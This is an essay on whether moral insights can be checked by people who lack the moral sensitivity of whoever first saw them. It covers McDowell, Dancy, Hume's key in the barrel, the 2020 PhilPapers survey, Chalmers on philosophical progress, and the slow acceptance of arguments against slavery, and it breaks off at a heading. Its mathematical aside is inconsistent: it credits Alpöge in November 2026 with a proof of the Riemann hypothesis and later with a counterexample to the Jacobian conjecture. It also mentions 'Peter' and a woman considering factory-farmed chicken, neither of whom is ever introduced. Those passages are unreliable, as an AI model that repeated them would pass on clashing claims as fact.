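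The nurse's other moral views provide another test. Norcross points out that lower speed limits would save lives, yet most people accept higher ones for convenience. If the nurse does too, he already seems to let many small benefits outweigh a few deaths. He could answer that drivers share a small risk, which is different from condemning one known person to agony. Whether this difference matters is a further moral question, but he can consider it without thinking about headaches.

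After all this, the friend's claim may still seem as false to the nurse as ever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Shelly Kagan's suggestion that some moral intuitions are like optical illusions, which keep their appeal even when we know better. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal after someone has measured them. So if the nurse's intuition survives the argument, that is not much evidence that it is right. But a person who measures the lines can trust the ruler over her eyes. The nurse has only his friend's thirty steps and his other moral views, and he has to judge whether he is surer of those than of the intuition they contradict.

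## Whether checking requires the moral sensitivity of the person who saw it first

The nurse's friend gave him thirty steps to work through, but people who are good at noticing moral problems often can't offer such steps. Suppose a head of department introduces three colleagues to a visitor as "Dr Hall, Dr Meyer and Susan", although Susan also has a doctorate. One woman in the room winces and the others notice nothing. If they later ask her what was wrong, she may only be able to say that he slighted Susan and that they should have seen it.

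A moral sensibility is a trained capacity to notice what matters morally in a situation and how much it matters. The woman who winced has one. If her colleagues need the same sensibility to check what she says, only those who could have noticed the slight themselves can check it.

### Moral knowledge as a kind of seeing

Aristotle thought it was hard to state in general how angry a person may get, with whom and for how long, before he deserves blame. That depends on the particular facts, and "judgment depends on perception", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) quotes him. He thought that general claims about how to act hold only for the most part, and that people of practical wisdom see what to do in each case because of their upbringing and experience. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he advises taking the unproved opinions of experienced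 people as seriously as proofs, because experience has given them an eye for these things.

Iris Murdoch gave the best-known modern example in "The Idea of Perfection", an essay in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). A mother, M, thinks that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but vulgar and childish, though M always treats her beautifully. M then reminds herself that she may be snobbish and jealous, looks again, and gradually comes to see D as spontaneous and youthful. Murdoch supposes that D has died or moved abroad, so M has learned no new facts about her.

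M's sister could check part of this. She may know how jealous M used to be, which is a reason to distrust M's first opinion. But the second opinion could also be biased, since M has an obvious motive for thinking well of her son's wife. Murdoch allows that some people would say M is deluding herself, and stipulates that she isn't. To find out whether D was vulgar, the sister would have to think about D patiently and fairly, as M did.

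In *Virtue and Reason*, the philosopher John McDowell (1979) argued that virtue is itself a sensitivity to what situations require. A kind person reliably does what kindness requires, and does it because the situation requires it, so she must be aware of the requirement each time. McDowell calls this awareness "a sort of perceptual capacity". It must cover more than feelings. An act may upset one person when somebody else has a right to it, and a truly kind person has to recognise when that right matters more. McDowell extends this reasoning to all the virtues. On his view, someone who wants to confirm that an act was kind would also need good judgement about everything else that might have mattered.

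### Why kind acts may have nothing else in common

It might be kind to lend money to a friend, or to refuse because the friend gambles. It might also be kind to tell a friend that her novel is bad before she sends it to publishers, or to keep quiet about it because her father has just died. McDowell thinks that however carefully people wrote rules to capture their idea of virtue, applying those rules mechanically would sometimes strike them as wrong.

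McDowell argues that people can apply the word "kind" consistently without a rule, using an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008, thinking he is going on in the same way. His answers up to 1,000 fit both the teacher's rule and the one he now seems to be following, so they could not have guaranteed that he would continue as the teacher expected. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, people continue a series in the same way because they share a sense of what is similar to what. If that shared sense is enough for arithmetic, it can also be enough for consistent judgements of kindness.

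McDowell's argument supports the claim that people can be right about kindness, but it gives less support to the claim that they can check each other's judgments. He concedes in a note that mathematics has no hard cases of the kind he has in mind, where people disagree about whether a concept applies and no argument settles it. Practically everyone who learns to keep adding 2 writes 1,002 after 1,000, but people only partly share the responses that lead them to agree about kindness.

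McDowell drew the consequence for outsiders in a later essay, "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following", which Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, discusses at length. Suppose someone lists everything people correctly call kind, describing each item without moral words. McDowell argues that there may be no way to group exactly those items together using only such descriptions. Philosophers call this shapelessness. It leads to the following argument:

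1. To check whether a new act is kind, a person must be able to tell kind acts from others in cases she has not met before.
2. Someone who doesn't share the outlook of people who use the word could do this only by finding a pattern she can describe in other terms.
3. There may be no such pattern.
4. So she may be unable to check whether the act is kind.

Tsu gives the example of a Chinese idea of filial piety, in which an elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A foreigner might watch several such performances and see what they had in common, but still have no idea why they were acts of piety. He would then be unable to say which other acts the word "piety" covers.

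As Tsu notes, McDowell concludes only that there need be no pattern, so there could still be one. Also, few checkers are complete outsiders. McDowell allows that someone can appreciate a way of thinking from within without sharing it, if it is close enough to her own. A confidence trickster may know exactly what his victims will find kind, although kindness never moves him. McDowell would deny that the trickster sees what a kind person sees, because seeing it already gives a kind person a reason to act. But the trickster could still say which acts were kind, which may be all a checker needs to do.

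### Reasons that change sides

Particularism, whose best-known defender is Jonathan Dancy, is the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles, because a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the example of a funny remark. Suppose the best man at a wedding thinks of a joke that will make all the guests laugh. Their laughter is a reason to tell it. The next day at work he thinks of an equally funny joke about a mistake that a nervous trainee has just made in front of her clients. This time the laughter is a reason to keep quiet, because it would humiliate her.

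Particularists think that reasons work like this outside ethics too. Dancy's *Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. If something looks red to her, she normally has a reason to believe it is red, but after taking the drug she has a reason to believe it is blue.

If Dancy is right, it is hard to see what a certificate for a moral verdict could be. The number 83 is a certificate that 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90 because the rules of arithmetic connect the two. On his view, no such rule connects "Everyone would laugh" to the verdict that the best man should tell his joke, so it can't be a certificate for that verdict. The finder can describe the whole situation, but the checker still has to judge it for herself.

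A defender of principles might try to write the exceptions into the rule. Dancy considers the principle that my having promised to do something is a reason to do it, unless what I promised was immoral, somebody forced me to promise, and so on. He replies that my reason is simply that I promised, and the extra clauses only guarantee that my promise counts. This is a fair point about reasons, but a checker wants that guarantee. Because the list of exceptions ends in "and so on", she can't tell whether it is complete without considering every possible promise.

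Particularists think people can support their verdicts by pointing to a simpler case in which a feature clearly mattered and suggesting that it matters here too. In Dancy's view, such a comparison shows how things might well be in the present case, but not how they must be. It therefore gives a checker something useful to look for, but doesn't prove the verdict.

### Whether there is a pattern to learn

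In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that there must be a pattern in how facts affect moral verdicts. In their abstract's example, we hear that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. We then learn that she had to break it to save a life, and change our minds. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and we go back to our first verdict.

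 The verdict depends on the facts throughout, and the three philosophers think that it must depend on them in some regular way.

Tsu sets out their main argument. People learn a word such as "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply it to new cases and largely agree. This would be a mystery unless the examples had something in common. The common element might be complicated. For example, what all games have in common may be that each has at least one of three properties. If moral concepts have a pattern like this, an outsider could in principle learn it and use it to check new cases.

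Tsu collects several replies. Jay Garfield objects that a very complicated pattern would be too hard for people to learn, while a simple one should be easy to state, and nobody has stated one. Experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch suggest that people learn many concepts from typical examples. People take longer to identify a penguin as a bird than to identify a robin as one, which would be odd if they were looking for something that all birds share. McDowell answers that the pupil's sense of what is similar changes, and that this is no more mysterious than supposing that the pupil guesses a hidden formula from a few examples.

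Tsu also points out that people use the word "jade" consistently for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. He treats "either jadeite or nephrite" as too trivial to count as a real pattern. But it would work well for a checker, because a laboratory can test a stone for both minerals. She needs a list short enough to use, whether or not the items on it have anything deeper in common.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend moral principles while accepting that the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they argue that wise people can judge new cases reliably only if a limited number of features can be reasons, and a limited number of other features can strengthen or cancel those reasons in regular ways. People may be unaware of these regularities, just as English speakers can hear that "she have left" is wrong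 without thinking of the rule it breaks. Critics reply that McKeever and Ridge overestimate how reliable wise people are, and that moral skill might fail in very unfamiliar circumstances.

The comparison with grammar shows how someone could check a moral insight without moral sensitivity. A foreign student who can't hear the mistake can look up the verb in a grammar book. Nobody has written a comparable book for ethics, and even a limited number of morally relevant features could make one very long. If each of thirty features can be present or absent, there are more than a billion combinations. So even if McKeever and Ridge are right that principles exist, people who can't state them will still have to rely on their own moral sensitivity to check most verdicts.

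### Noticing a slight and confirming it

People notice things much more easily when somebody tells them where to look. When the woman who winced tells her colleagues that the head of department used everyone's title except Susan's, most of them will probably see the slight at once, and some will be embarrassed to have missed it. The philosopher David Hume observed the same thing about literature in *Of the Standard of Taste*. Many people, he wrote, have only a "faint and dubious perception of beauty" when left to themselves, but can enjoy a fine stroke that somebody points out to them.

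Noticing a morally important fact is harder than checking that it matters, because a situation contains so many facts. McDowell describes someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Her kindness lies partly in seeing the friend's trouble, out of several facts that could have guided her, as the one that matters. Another guest might think only about the food and the music until somebody tells him that their friend is upset and would welcome company. He then has one fact to consider, and he may agree immediately that it matters more than the party.

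People therefore need less sensibility to confirm a moral observation than to make it, but they still need some. Explaining subtle sexism to Peter only sometimes got him to see it. McDowell grants that a skilful description only sometimes brings a person to see a case differently, and that even a good one doesn't compel agreement as a proof does. Hume thought moral feelings were especially hard to change. He wrote that readers of old books can easily enter into opinions they don't share, but that it takes "a very violent effort" to change what they approve of and blame.

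A person can also see a slight that isn't there because somebody has told her to look for one. Susan might have asked the head of department to drop her title because she dislikes it. The colleagues could then all wrongly agree that he had slighted her. They can guard against this by asking Susan, and by asking themselves whether they would have agreed just as readily if their colleague had objected to an innocent remark.

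Pointing out a feature of a situation is also better at showing that it matters than at showing what to do. The colleagues may see that the introduction slighted Susan and still not know whether to correct it in front of the visitor, which depends on what Susan would want, what the visitor made of it and perhaps much else. Drawing their attention to one fact draws it away from others, and if Dancy is right, any of those could change how much the first fact counts, or whether it counts for or against correcting the introduction.

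### The key in the barrel

Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* to explain what he meant by delicate taste. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine that is supposed to be excellent. One finds it good except for a slight taste of leather. The other also finds it good but notices a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

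The people who laughed could find out that they were wrong just by looking in the barrel, without becoming better tasters. Hume adds that the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the barrel, but it would have been much harder for them to convince anyone.

Some moral perceptions can be vindicated in nearly the same way. Suppose one of the trainee's colleagues senses that the jokes about her are wearing her down, while the others think she enjoys them. A month later she resigns and explains that she had been dreading every meeting. Her explanation works much like the key in the barrel, because people who had noticed nothing can understand it. It confirms that the jokes hurt her but not that they were wrong, since somebody could still say that she should have toughened up. The key likewise proved that there was iron in the wine, but not that wine is worse for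 tasting of iron.

Hume himself compared finding the key to finding a general rule of art. To silence a bad critic, he proposed the following steps:

1. Show him a principle about what pleases or displeases.
2. Illustrate it with examples in which he feels the effect himself.
3. Show that the same principle applies to the work he has misjudged.

The critic must then conclude that the fault lies in himself. Hume says that such principles come from observing qualities singly and in a high degree, as one might learn the taste of iron from a strong dose. The woman who winced could similarly ask her colleagues to imagine a head of department who introduces twenty men by their titles and twenty women by their first names. Someone who sees nothing wrong with the original introduction may well object to this one, and then has to explain why the same thing is harmless on a smaller scale.

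A particularist will reply that the number of introductions may make all the difference, since forty reveal a policy and one may be a slip of the tongue. This reply is reasonable, so Hume's method does not force the doubter to concede. But the doubter now has a specific difference to defend, and his colleagues can ask whether the head of department has made the same slip before.

Hume also suggested examining the judges. A good critic has strong sense and delicate feeling, has practised and made many comparisons, and is free of prejudice. Hume thought whether someone has these qualities is a question of fact, though he admitted people would often dispute it. M's sister was checking M in this way when she considered M's jealousy. But people who share a judge's prejudices find them hard to detect. In the same essay, Hume remarks that the coarsest painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with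 admiration, and he evidently did not think the remark counted against him as a judge.

### Teaching a checker to see

Someone who can't confirm a moral observation may be able to learn how. McDowell describes the usual method, in which a teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few cases and says something about why. After this very limited instruction, pupils go on to judge new cases by themselves. Dancy gives the example of an adolescent who has never accepted that tact matters. Once somebody gets him to see its importance on one occasion, he knows what to look for on others.

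Benedict Smith (2011), in *Perception and the myth of the moral given*, raises the worry that if moral knowledge were just a matter of seeing, it would be hard to understand how anyone teaches it to children. McDowell's answer relies on the explanations that accompany examples. A parent who tells a child that a remark was unkind also explains that Grandma had spent all day cooking. The child already knows what it is like to have his work go unappreciated, so the explanation connects the remark to something he can feel. It would not help a child without such feelings.

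Testimony can do the same for adults. Susan might tell her colleagues that after such introductions visitors often take her for an assistant and ask Dr Hall their questions. If her colleagues just take her word that the introduction was wrong, they are deferring to her. But she has also given them facts they can connect with the slight, and after a few such conversations one of them may notice the next slight before she mentions it. He has then acquired some of the sensibility he lacked, and can check her judgements instead of only trusting them.

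Susan's colleague is a less independent check on her than a stranger would be, because she taught him what to look for. Bad teachers can produce agreement in the same way. A sect might train its recruits to see disloyalty in a letter home, and after a year they would sincerely report that they could now see what they had once missed. Their experience might be no different from his.

There are some ways to tell the two apart. Susan's colleague can ask other women, including some who have never met her, whether they have had the same experience, and he can watch whom the visitors address. A sect that forbids its recruits to talk to outsiders prevents this kind of comparison. But these tests mostly check what happens to people. If the dispute is about how much that matters, the colleague has to rely on the sensibility Susan helped him develop.

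If a person needs five years of training before he can confirm what somebody else saw, checking the first case may take him about as long as finding it would have. Later cases take less time to check because he keeps the ability, but by then he can find many of them himself.

On McDowell's account, someone who sees that a friend's trouble matters more than a party already has a reason to leave the party. A person who acquires a new moral sensibility to check a claim will therefore come to care about different things and probably act differently. They have to decide whether to go through with this training before they can tell whether the claim is right, and if the training misleads them, they may no longer be able to see what was wrong with it.

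## What disagreement among professional philosophers shows

Philosophers spend years learning to assess arguments, and those who work on ethics have mostly read the same papers about trolleys, drowning children and future populations. They still disagree, which suggests an argument that moral insights are hard to check:

1. If moral insights were easy to verify, competent people who had seen the same arguments would agree about them.
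2. Moral philosophers are competent and have seen the same arguments.
3. Moral philosophers do not agree.
4. So moral insights are not easy to verify.

Peter van Inwagen, in *Quam dilecta*, describes the same situation in another part of philosophy. He believes that nobody could have free will if earlier events determined everything people did. David Lewis, whom he greatly admired as a philosopher, rejected this belief even though he understood every argument van Inwagen could give for it. Van Inwagen's best guess was that he had some insight that Lewis lacked, but did not know how to communicate it. Nothing about such an insight shows other people that it is correct, so Lewis had no way to check it.

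### The PhilPapers survey

The best evidence for line 3 comes from Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. They invited 7,685 philosophers to take part, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed the survey. The invitations went to permanent and tenure-track staff in six mainly English-speaking countries, and to philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. These are the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

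| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is ethics mainly about character (virtue ethics), duties (deontology) or outcomes (consequentialism)? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31%, other 18% |
| Should one divert a trolley from five people onto one? | Yes 63%, no 13%, other 23% |
| Should one push a man off a footbridge to save five? | Yes 22%, no 56%, other 22% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals, or animal products such as milk? | Both 48%, only animal products 26%, neither 18%, other 10% |
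| Is moral realism true? | Yes 62%, no 26%, other 12% |

Some rows add up to more than 100% because people could choose several answers. "Other" includes people who were undecided or thought the question unclear.

Two philosophers picked at random from those who took a side on the footbridge case would disagree about 40% of the time, compared with 50% if they had answered by tossing coins.

Many respondents work on logic or the philosophy of physics and may have read little ethics, so line 2 is doubtful for them. But specialists disagree too. Leaving out "other" answers, 88% of specialists in normative ethics would divert the trolley, compared with 82% of other philosophers, and 24% would push the man, compared with 29%. About half of the specialists favour deontology. Specialists in applied ethics are about as divided as other philosophers over whether it is permissible to eat meat, but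 they lean the other way, with 41% thinking it is, compared with 55% of other philosophers.

Bourget and Chalmers asked some of the same questions in 2009. In comparable departments, support for moral realism rose from 56% in 2009 to 60% in 2020. None of the three moral theories gained support, and the share of philosophers who did not choose exactly one of them rose from 32% to 38%. Opposition to diverting the trolley rose from 8% to 12%, but this may be partly an effect of question order, because the 2009 survey did not include the footbridge case. In 2020, among philosophers who would not push the man, 84% of those who saw the trolley question first would divert the trolley, compared with 67% of those who saw the footbridge question first.

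### Chalmers on the lack of convergence

Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that philosophers have converged on true answers to their big questions much less than mathematicians and natural scientists have. He compares the 23 problems that David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900 with the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He counted about ten of Hilbert's problems as clearly solved and seven as partly solved, but found universal agreement on none of Russell's. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 has since settled part of Hilbert's eighth problem. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) still finds no convergence on the big questions, although the amount that professional philosophers write has grown over the long term.

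Chalmers's immediate explanation is that philosophers can usually deny a premise without giving up much else. He calls a premise a consensus premise if the community thinks it can't be denied, or can be denied only by giving up an enormous amount. Mathematicians can derive surprising conclusions from such premises, but philosophers rarely can. When Chalmers meets an argument against his own views, he sometimes responds with a reversal, and his opponents do the same to him. Each reversal may be reasonable, but together they let both sides keep their views.

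He then looks for a deeper explanation and considers seven, each of which he thinks may be partly right:

| Possible explanation | Chalmers's reservation |
|---|---|
| Once people can settle a philosophical question, it becomes part of a new subject, such as psychology. | This does not explain why the remaining questions are so hard. |
| There is no objective truth to converge on. | This applies only in some areas, though he has some sympathy for it in ethics. |
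| People use the same words to mean different things. | Real disagreement often remains after they clarify their terms. |
| Philosophical claims are a long way from any data. | So are many claims in science and mathematics. |
| Careers and influential teachers affect which views spread. | They affect science too. |
| Human minds have some flaw that hides philosophical truths. | Someone still has to say what the flaw is and why it affects philosophy in particular. |
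| Humans did not evolve to be good at philosophy. | They did not obviously evolve to be good at abstract mathematics either. |

Some of these explanations would make line 1 of the argument from disagreement false. If moral truth depends on each person's own attitudes, or if two philosophers mean different things by "wrong", they can disagree even though neither has made a mistake in checking. But if the explanation is distance from data, the argument looks much stronger, because philosophers would have nothing firm to check their moral premises against.

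### Van Inwagen's ideal audience

A philosophical argument might be good even if real philosophers reject it. *The Problem of Evil and the Argument from Evil* (van Inwagen, 2002) therefore proposes an idealised test. Someone presents the argument as well as possible to an ideal audience that has no view about its conclusion, while an ideal critic points out any weaknesses. If the audience remains unconvinced after as much time as anyone could want, the argument fails.

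Van Inwagen considered counting an argument as successful only if it could convert a determined opponent. According to *Evil and Philosophical Failure*, he rejected this standard because he doubted that any argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion could meet it. But he also knows of no such argument that would pass his easier test, which is to convince an ideal audience. He reasons that if a well-known argument could do this, its conclusion would probably have won over more philosophers by now.

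Chalmers replies that human beings are too far from ideal for this to follow. Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly object to the test itself. *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* (2017), which defends van Inwagen, reports their claim that the idea of ideal agnostics is incoherent when the argument is a perfect example of a successful one. Their worry may be that ideal reasoners would already have thought of such a good argument, so none of them would still be agnostic. But this assumes that ideal reasoners are as good at finding arguments as at checking them. An audience that could check any argument but think of very few could still learn from the debate.

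Chalmers suggests a more modest test: whether an argument would persuade every competent person who had not yet made up their mind. He thinks few arguments for positive philosophical conclusions would pass. This test better fits the woman wondering about factory-farmed chicken, who is competent and undecided but far from an ideal reasoner. The survey can't show whether arguments would persuade people like her, because most philosophers had moral views before they read the literature, and Chalmers observes that arguments change more minds when people start out undecided. Line 2 therefore needs strengthening, since philosophers can all have seen an argument without assessing it open-mindedly.

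### Agreement that the survey leaves out

Surveys tend to ask about live disputes, so they tend to miss questions that people now agree on. Chalmers accepts that whether all people are equal may be one such question. He adds that philosophers' agreement about equality reflects a wider change in society, so it may not show that they checked the arguments well. He also thinks that disputes have ended in agreement less often in philosophy than in the hard sciences. His comparison of Hilbert and Russell avoids the problem because it starts with questions that were open in their time.

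Philosophers also agree on many negative claims. Chalmers once asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly all philosophers think succeed. One suggestion was the case of the surgeon who kills a patient for his organs, as an argument against simple versions of utilitarianism. This suggests that some moral counterexamples are easy to check. But many utilitarians have moved to more complicated versions, such as the view that people should normally follow ordinary moral rules instead of calculating consequences. Chalmers thinks arguments typically eliminate small parts of a general view and leave the rest intact.

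Philosophers also widely agree on conditional claims, such as which premises of the Mere Addition argument a person must reject to avoid its conclusion. People can check these claims largely by logic. This suggests that philosophers mostly agree when rules can settle a question and disagree when they have to judge a premise for themselves.

Philosophers may also agree about the reasons but disagree about how much each one weighs. Suppose one thinks that pushing a man to his death is as bad as letting four people die, and another thinks it is as bad as letting six die. They give opposite answers about the footbridge case, where pushing him would save five. But neither would push him to save three, and both would to save ten, so they disagree less than their yes-or-no answers suggest.

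The survey did not measure how much weight philosophers give to each reason, so it can't show how often they disagree only about weights. Some disagreements are clearly about which reasons count, since a few philosophers deny that the number of people saved matters at all. Where philosophers disagree only about weights, an outsider can be more confident about what matters, but she still has to decide whether to push the man off the footbridge.

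### A joint statement on the Repugnant Conclusion

In 2021 a group of 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers published a statement of what they agreed on in population ethics. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, make three claims:

- The fact that a theory implies the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to show that the theory is inadequate.
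- The fact that many plausible principles imply it is not a reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent.
- Other properties of a theory matter too, and may prove decisive.

They do not say whether the Repugnant Conclusion is true, whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favour, or even whether it is well defined.

They reached the three claims by different routes, and each of them accepts at least one of these:

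- People's reaction to the conclusion may be unreliable, because they can't grasp such large numbers or because they imagine barely good lives as bad ones.
- The impossibility theorems may be strong arguments that the conclusion is true.
- A theory that implies the conclusion may never recommend anything repugnant in practice, because such enormous populations may be impossible.
- There may be no clear meaning of "a life worth living" outside a particular context.
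- If a theory evaluates outcomes by how they affect particular people, it may find nothing wrong with a huge population whose members could not have had better lives.

Some signatories reject one or more of these arguments. Torbjörn Tännsjö, for example, has long argued that people ought to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, while others take no side on it. They agree that showing a theory implies the Repugnant Conclusion isn't enough by itself to dismiss the theory, though its opponents may still count this heavily against it.

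This agreement is an achievement because it rules out a move that had shaped the subject for decades. But it claims much less than an answer to Parfit's problem would, and the list of signatories leaves out people who would have refused to sign. Zuber and colleagues acknowledge that Parfit himself might never have agreed, though late in life he called some of his earlier reasoning a mistake, on the grounds that people can't reject a strong argument merely by saying that its conclusion is implausible.

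### Whether the difficulty lies in finding or checking

If moral insights were hard to find but easy to check, we would expect long periods of confusion, each ending soon after someone published the right argument. This happened in mathematics when Alpöge posted his counterexample. Moral philosophers have published detailed arguments for all the main theories, yet the disputes continue, which suggests that the difficulty lies at least partly in checking.

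However, the right arguments might not exist yet. Van Inwagen and Colin McGinn have suggested that human beings aren't clever enough to answer the big questions of philosophy. If so, philosophers disagree because nobody has shown them a good enough argument, and we can't tell from their disagreement whether they would recognise one. But people who were good at checking arguments would notice that the existing ones were inadequate and say they were undecided. In the survey, 78% took a side on the footbridge case. Some were only leaning towards an answer and may have had considerable doubt, but many philosophers defend their moral theories with confidence.

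The survey also gives a rough lower limit on how often philosophers are wrong. If there is a correct answer about the footbridge, at least 28% of those who took a side got it wrong. If there is a correct answer about eating animals, the minimum is nearly half of those who chose one of the three positions. These figures should make people cautious about relying on any single philosopher's verdict, but they are not error rates for checking an argument, since the survey did not ask anyone to check one.

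Individual philosophers may still be good checkers. *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* separates the claim that philosophy has made little progress from the claim that philosophers are unreliable. Those who make the second claim argue that because nobody can tell which philosophers are reliable, none is justified in their views. Chalmers disagrees. He thinks he would still know he was conscious no matter how many of his colleagues denied it, and that a good argument can give one person knowledge even when others reject the argument. A philosopher who has judged the footbridge case correctly may have such knowledge, but that doesn't help an outsider work out which philosopher that is.

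### Whether agreement would be better evidence

Julia Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, asks whether agreement among moral philosophers would be a sign that they were right. She uses a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each has a 40% chance. As the group grows, these figures get closer to 100% and 0%.

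Smith thinks philosophers may be independent enough for their agreement to count as evidence, because they read each other's work but seldom adopt a view just because somebody else holds it. But she doubts that they are reliable enough. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and to judge it more favourably. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, and each group was more convinced by the one that supported its own side. Intelligence does not seem to protect people from this bias. Smith concludes that on many philosophical questions, agreement among philosophers would give no reason to believe the answer.

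That conclusion seems too strong. The bias can keep people attached to views they already hold, but it would not easily explain agreement among philosophers who started with opposite views. Smith may also overestimate how independent philosophers' views are, because people can share a mistake without copying each other. They may have had the same teachers, or the subject may attract similar people. Chalmers suggests that a distinction Quine had attacked was unpopular for decades partly because of Quine's power in the profession and his influence on graduate students.

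Philosophers agree fairly widely on a few practical questions. Of those who answered, 82% think abortion in the first three months is permissible, and 75% think capital punishment is not. But they also have similar politics, with 53% favouring socialism and 30% capitalism. Their answers on abortion closely track their religious beliefs. The correlation between accepting abortion and believing in God is −0.65, where −1 would be perfect opposition. Most philosophers may accept abortion because the arguments persuaded them, or because they were secular and liberal before they read any.

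Specialists' views raise the same difficulty. In the philosophy of religion, 78% of specialists who took a side believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The specialists may have found good arguments that their colleagues have missed, but many probably chose the subject because they already believed. Researchers would need to survey people before and after they studied philosophy to separate the effects of argument from those of selection. Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers of people who took their survey in both 2009 and 2020, but those people were already professional philosophers in 2009.

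## How long moral arguments took to be accepted

Mathematicians confirmed Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on the day he posted it. By contrast, a bishop condemned slavery around the year 380, and Britain didn't abolish it until 1833. People took more than 1,400 years to accept the argument against slavery, but for most of that time hardly anyone had heard it. Only the delay after an argument becomes widely known could count as evidence that it was hard to check.

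### Slavery

Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, argued against slavery in a sermon on a verse of Ecclesiastes in which a king boasts of his slaves, cattle and sheep. *A fuller extract from Gregory of Nyssa on the evils of slavery* (Pearse, 2019) reprints the passage in English. Gregory argues that God gave human beings authority over animals but not over each other. He asks the slave owner, "What price did you put on rationality?" He adds that masters and slaves have the same ancestors, breathe the same air, fall ill in the same ways and turn to the same dust, so a master's only title to a slave is a piece of paper that worms could eat.

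One of Gregory's arguments has a doubtful step. He reasons that God left people free even after they had sinned, so no human being may enslave them. *Slavery criticism in the ‘Homily IV on the Ecclesiastes’* points out that this confuses free will with the legal status of a free person, since a slave can have free will without being legally free. His comparison of masters with slaves doesn't depend on that step, and anyone who had met a slave could confirm most of it.

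Hart (2009), in *The 'Whole Humanity'*, knows of no other ancient text that condemns slavery as fiercely as Gregory of Nyssa's homily. But Gregory did not call for abolition, and Huffmaster (2019) notes that he did not clearly tell his listeners to free their slaves. Scholars still disagree about whether he wanted them to.

In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery. Their protest, transcribed in the National Park Service's *Germantown Friends’ First Protest Against Slavery, 1688*, starts from two rules that Quakers already accepted: people should treat others as they would want to be treated, "macking no difference of what generation, descent or Colour they are", and they should not steal. The four men thought that buying a stolen person was as bad as stealing one. They asked anyone who disagreed to explain how Christians could be free to do this.

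The meetings that received the protest gave no such explanation. The local meeting passed it to a regional one, which called it "a thing of too great a weight for this meeting to determine" and recommended it to the Yearly Meeting. The Yearly Meeting declined to judge the question because it affected so many other places, according to minutes quoted in Mueller's *Protest, 1688*. The protest then went unnoticed until 1844, when a Quaker journal printed it.

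Pennsylvania's Quakers heard the argument again from Benjamin Lay, a former sailor who had seen slavery in Barbados. In 1738 he published a book in which he called slave-keeping the greatest sin in the world. At that year's Yearly Meeting he asked how people who professed the golden rule could keep slaves, then ran his sword through a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice and spattered the slave owners. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The “Quaker Comet” Was the Greatest Abolitionist You’ve Never Heard Of*, most Quakers in Philadelphia owned slaves, including at least three of their four main leaders. The Quakers expelled Lay. According to Kaharas's *Benjamin Lay*, he had published without the approval of the Quaker censors and had attacked other members in public, so his argument was not the only reason for the expulsion. In 1758 the Yearly Meeting began to discipline members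 who traded slaves, and in 1776 it stopped allowing members to own them.

Britain moved at a similar pace once campaigners formed a committee against the slave trade in 1787. Within a few years, according to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), the country was full of antislavery pamphlets and petitions, and people of different classes and churches were boycotting slave-grown sugar. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833, after repeated resistance by enslaved people in the Caribbean.

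### Bentham's unpublished essay

Around 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote a defence of sex between men, which was then a hanging offence. Bentham (1978), in *Offences Against One's Self*, says he had been "tormenting" himself for years to find a good reason for such severe punishment. He looked for harm in three places:

- The act causes no pain to the people involved, since both are willing.
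- It gives nobody else a reason to be afraid, because it involves only those who choose it.
- It may encourage others to do the same, but that is harmless if the act is.

Montesquieu had suggested that the practice weakened men. Bentham replied that it was common among the soldiers of Greece and Rome, whom everyone considered braver than modern ones. Voltaire had suggested that it would end the human race if it became general. Bentham replied that men could keep up the population with less than a hundredth of their sexual activity. He added that if reducing the population justified burning such men alive, celibate monks deserved to be roasted over a slow fire.

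Bentham wrote an essay defending sex between men, though the acts disgusted him and he called them abominations. He tested this strong intuition by examining the reasons people gave for it, and found that none held up. He was afraid to publish the essay, so few people could repeat the test. The first fragment was printed in 1931, according to the blog Jesus in Love (2016), and the whole essay appeared in 1978, eleven years after Parliament had legalised private sex between men over 21 in England and Wales.

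Parliament's decision followed the Wolfenden Report of 1957, which also held that the criminal law should leave consenting adults alone in private. Revolutionary France had dropped sodomy from its criminal code in 1791, six years after Bentham wrote. The argument was no easier to check in France than in England, so the difficulty of checking it can't explain why England took so much longer.

### Wollstonecraft and Mill

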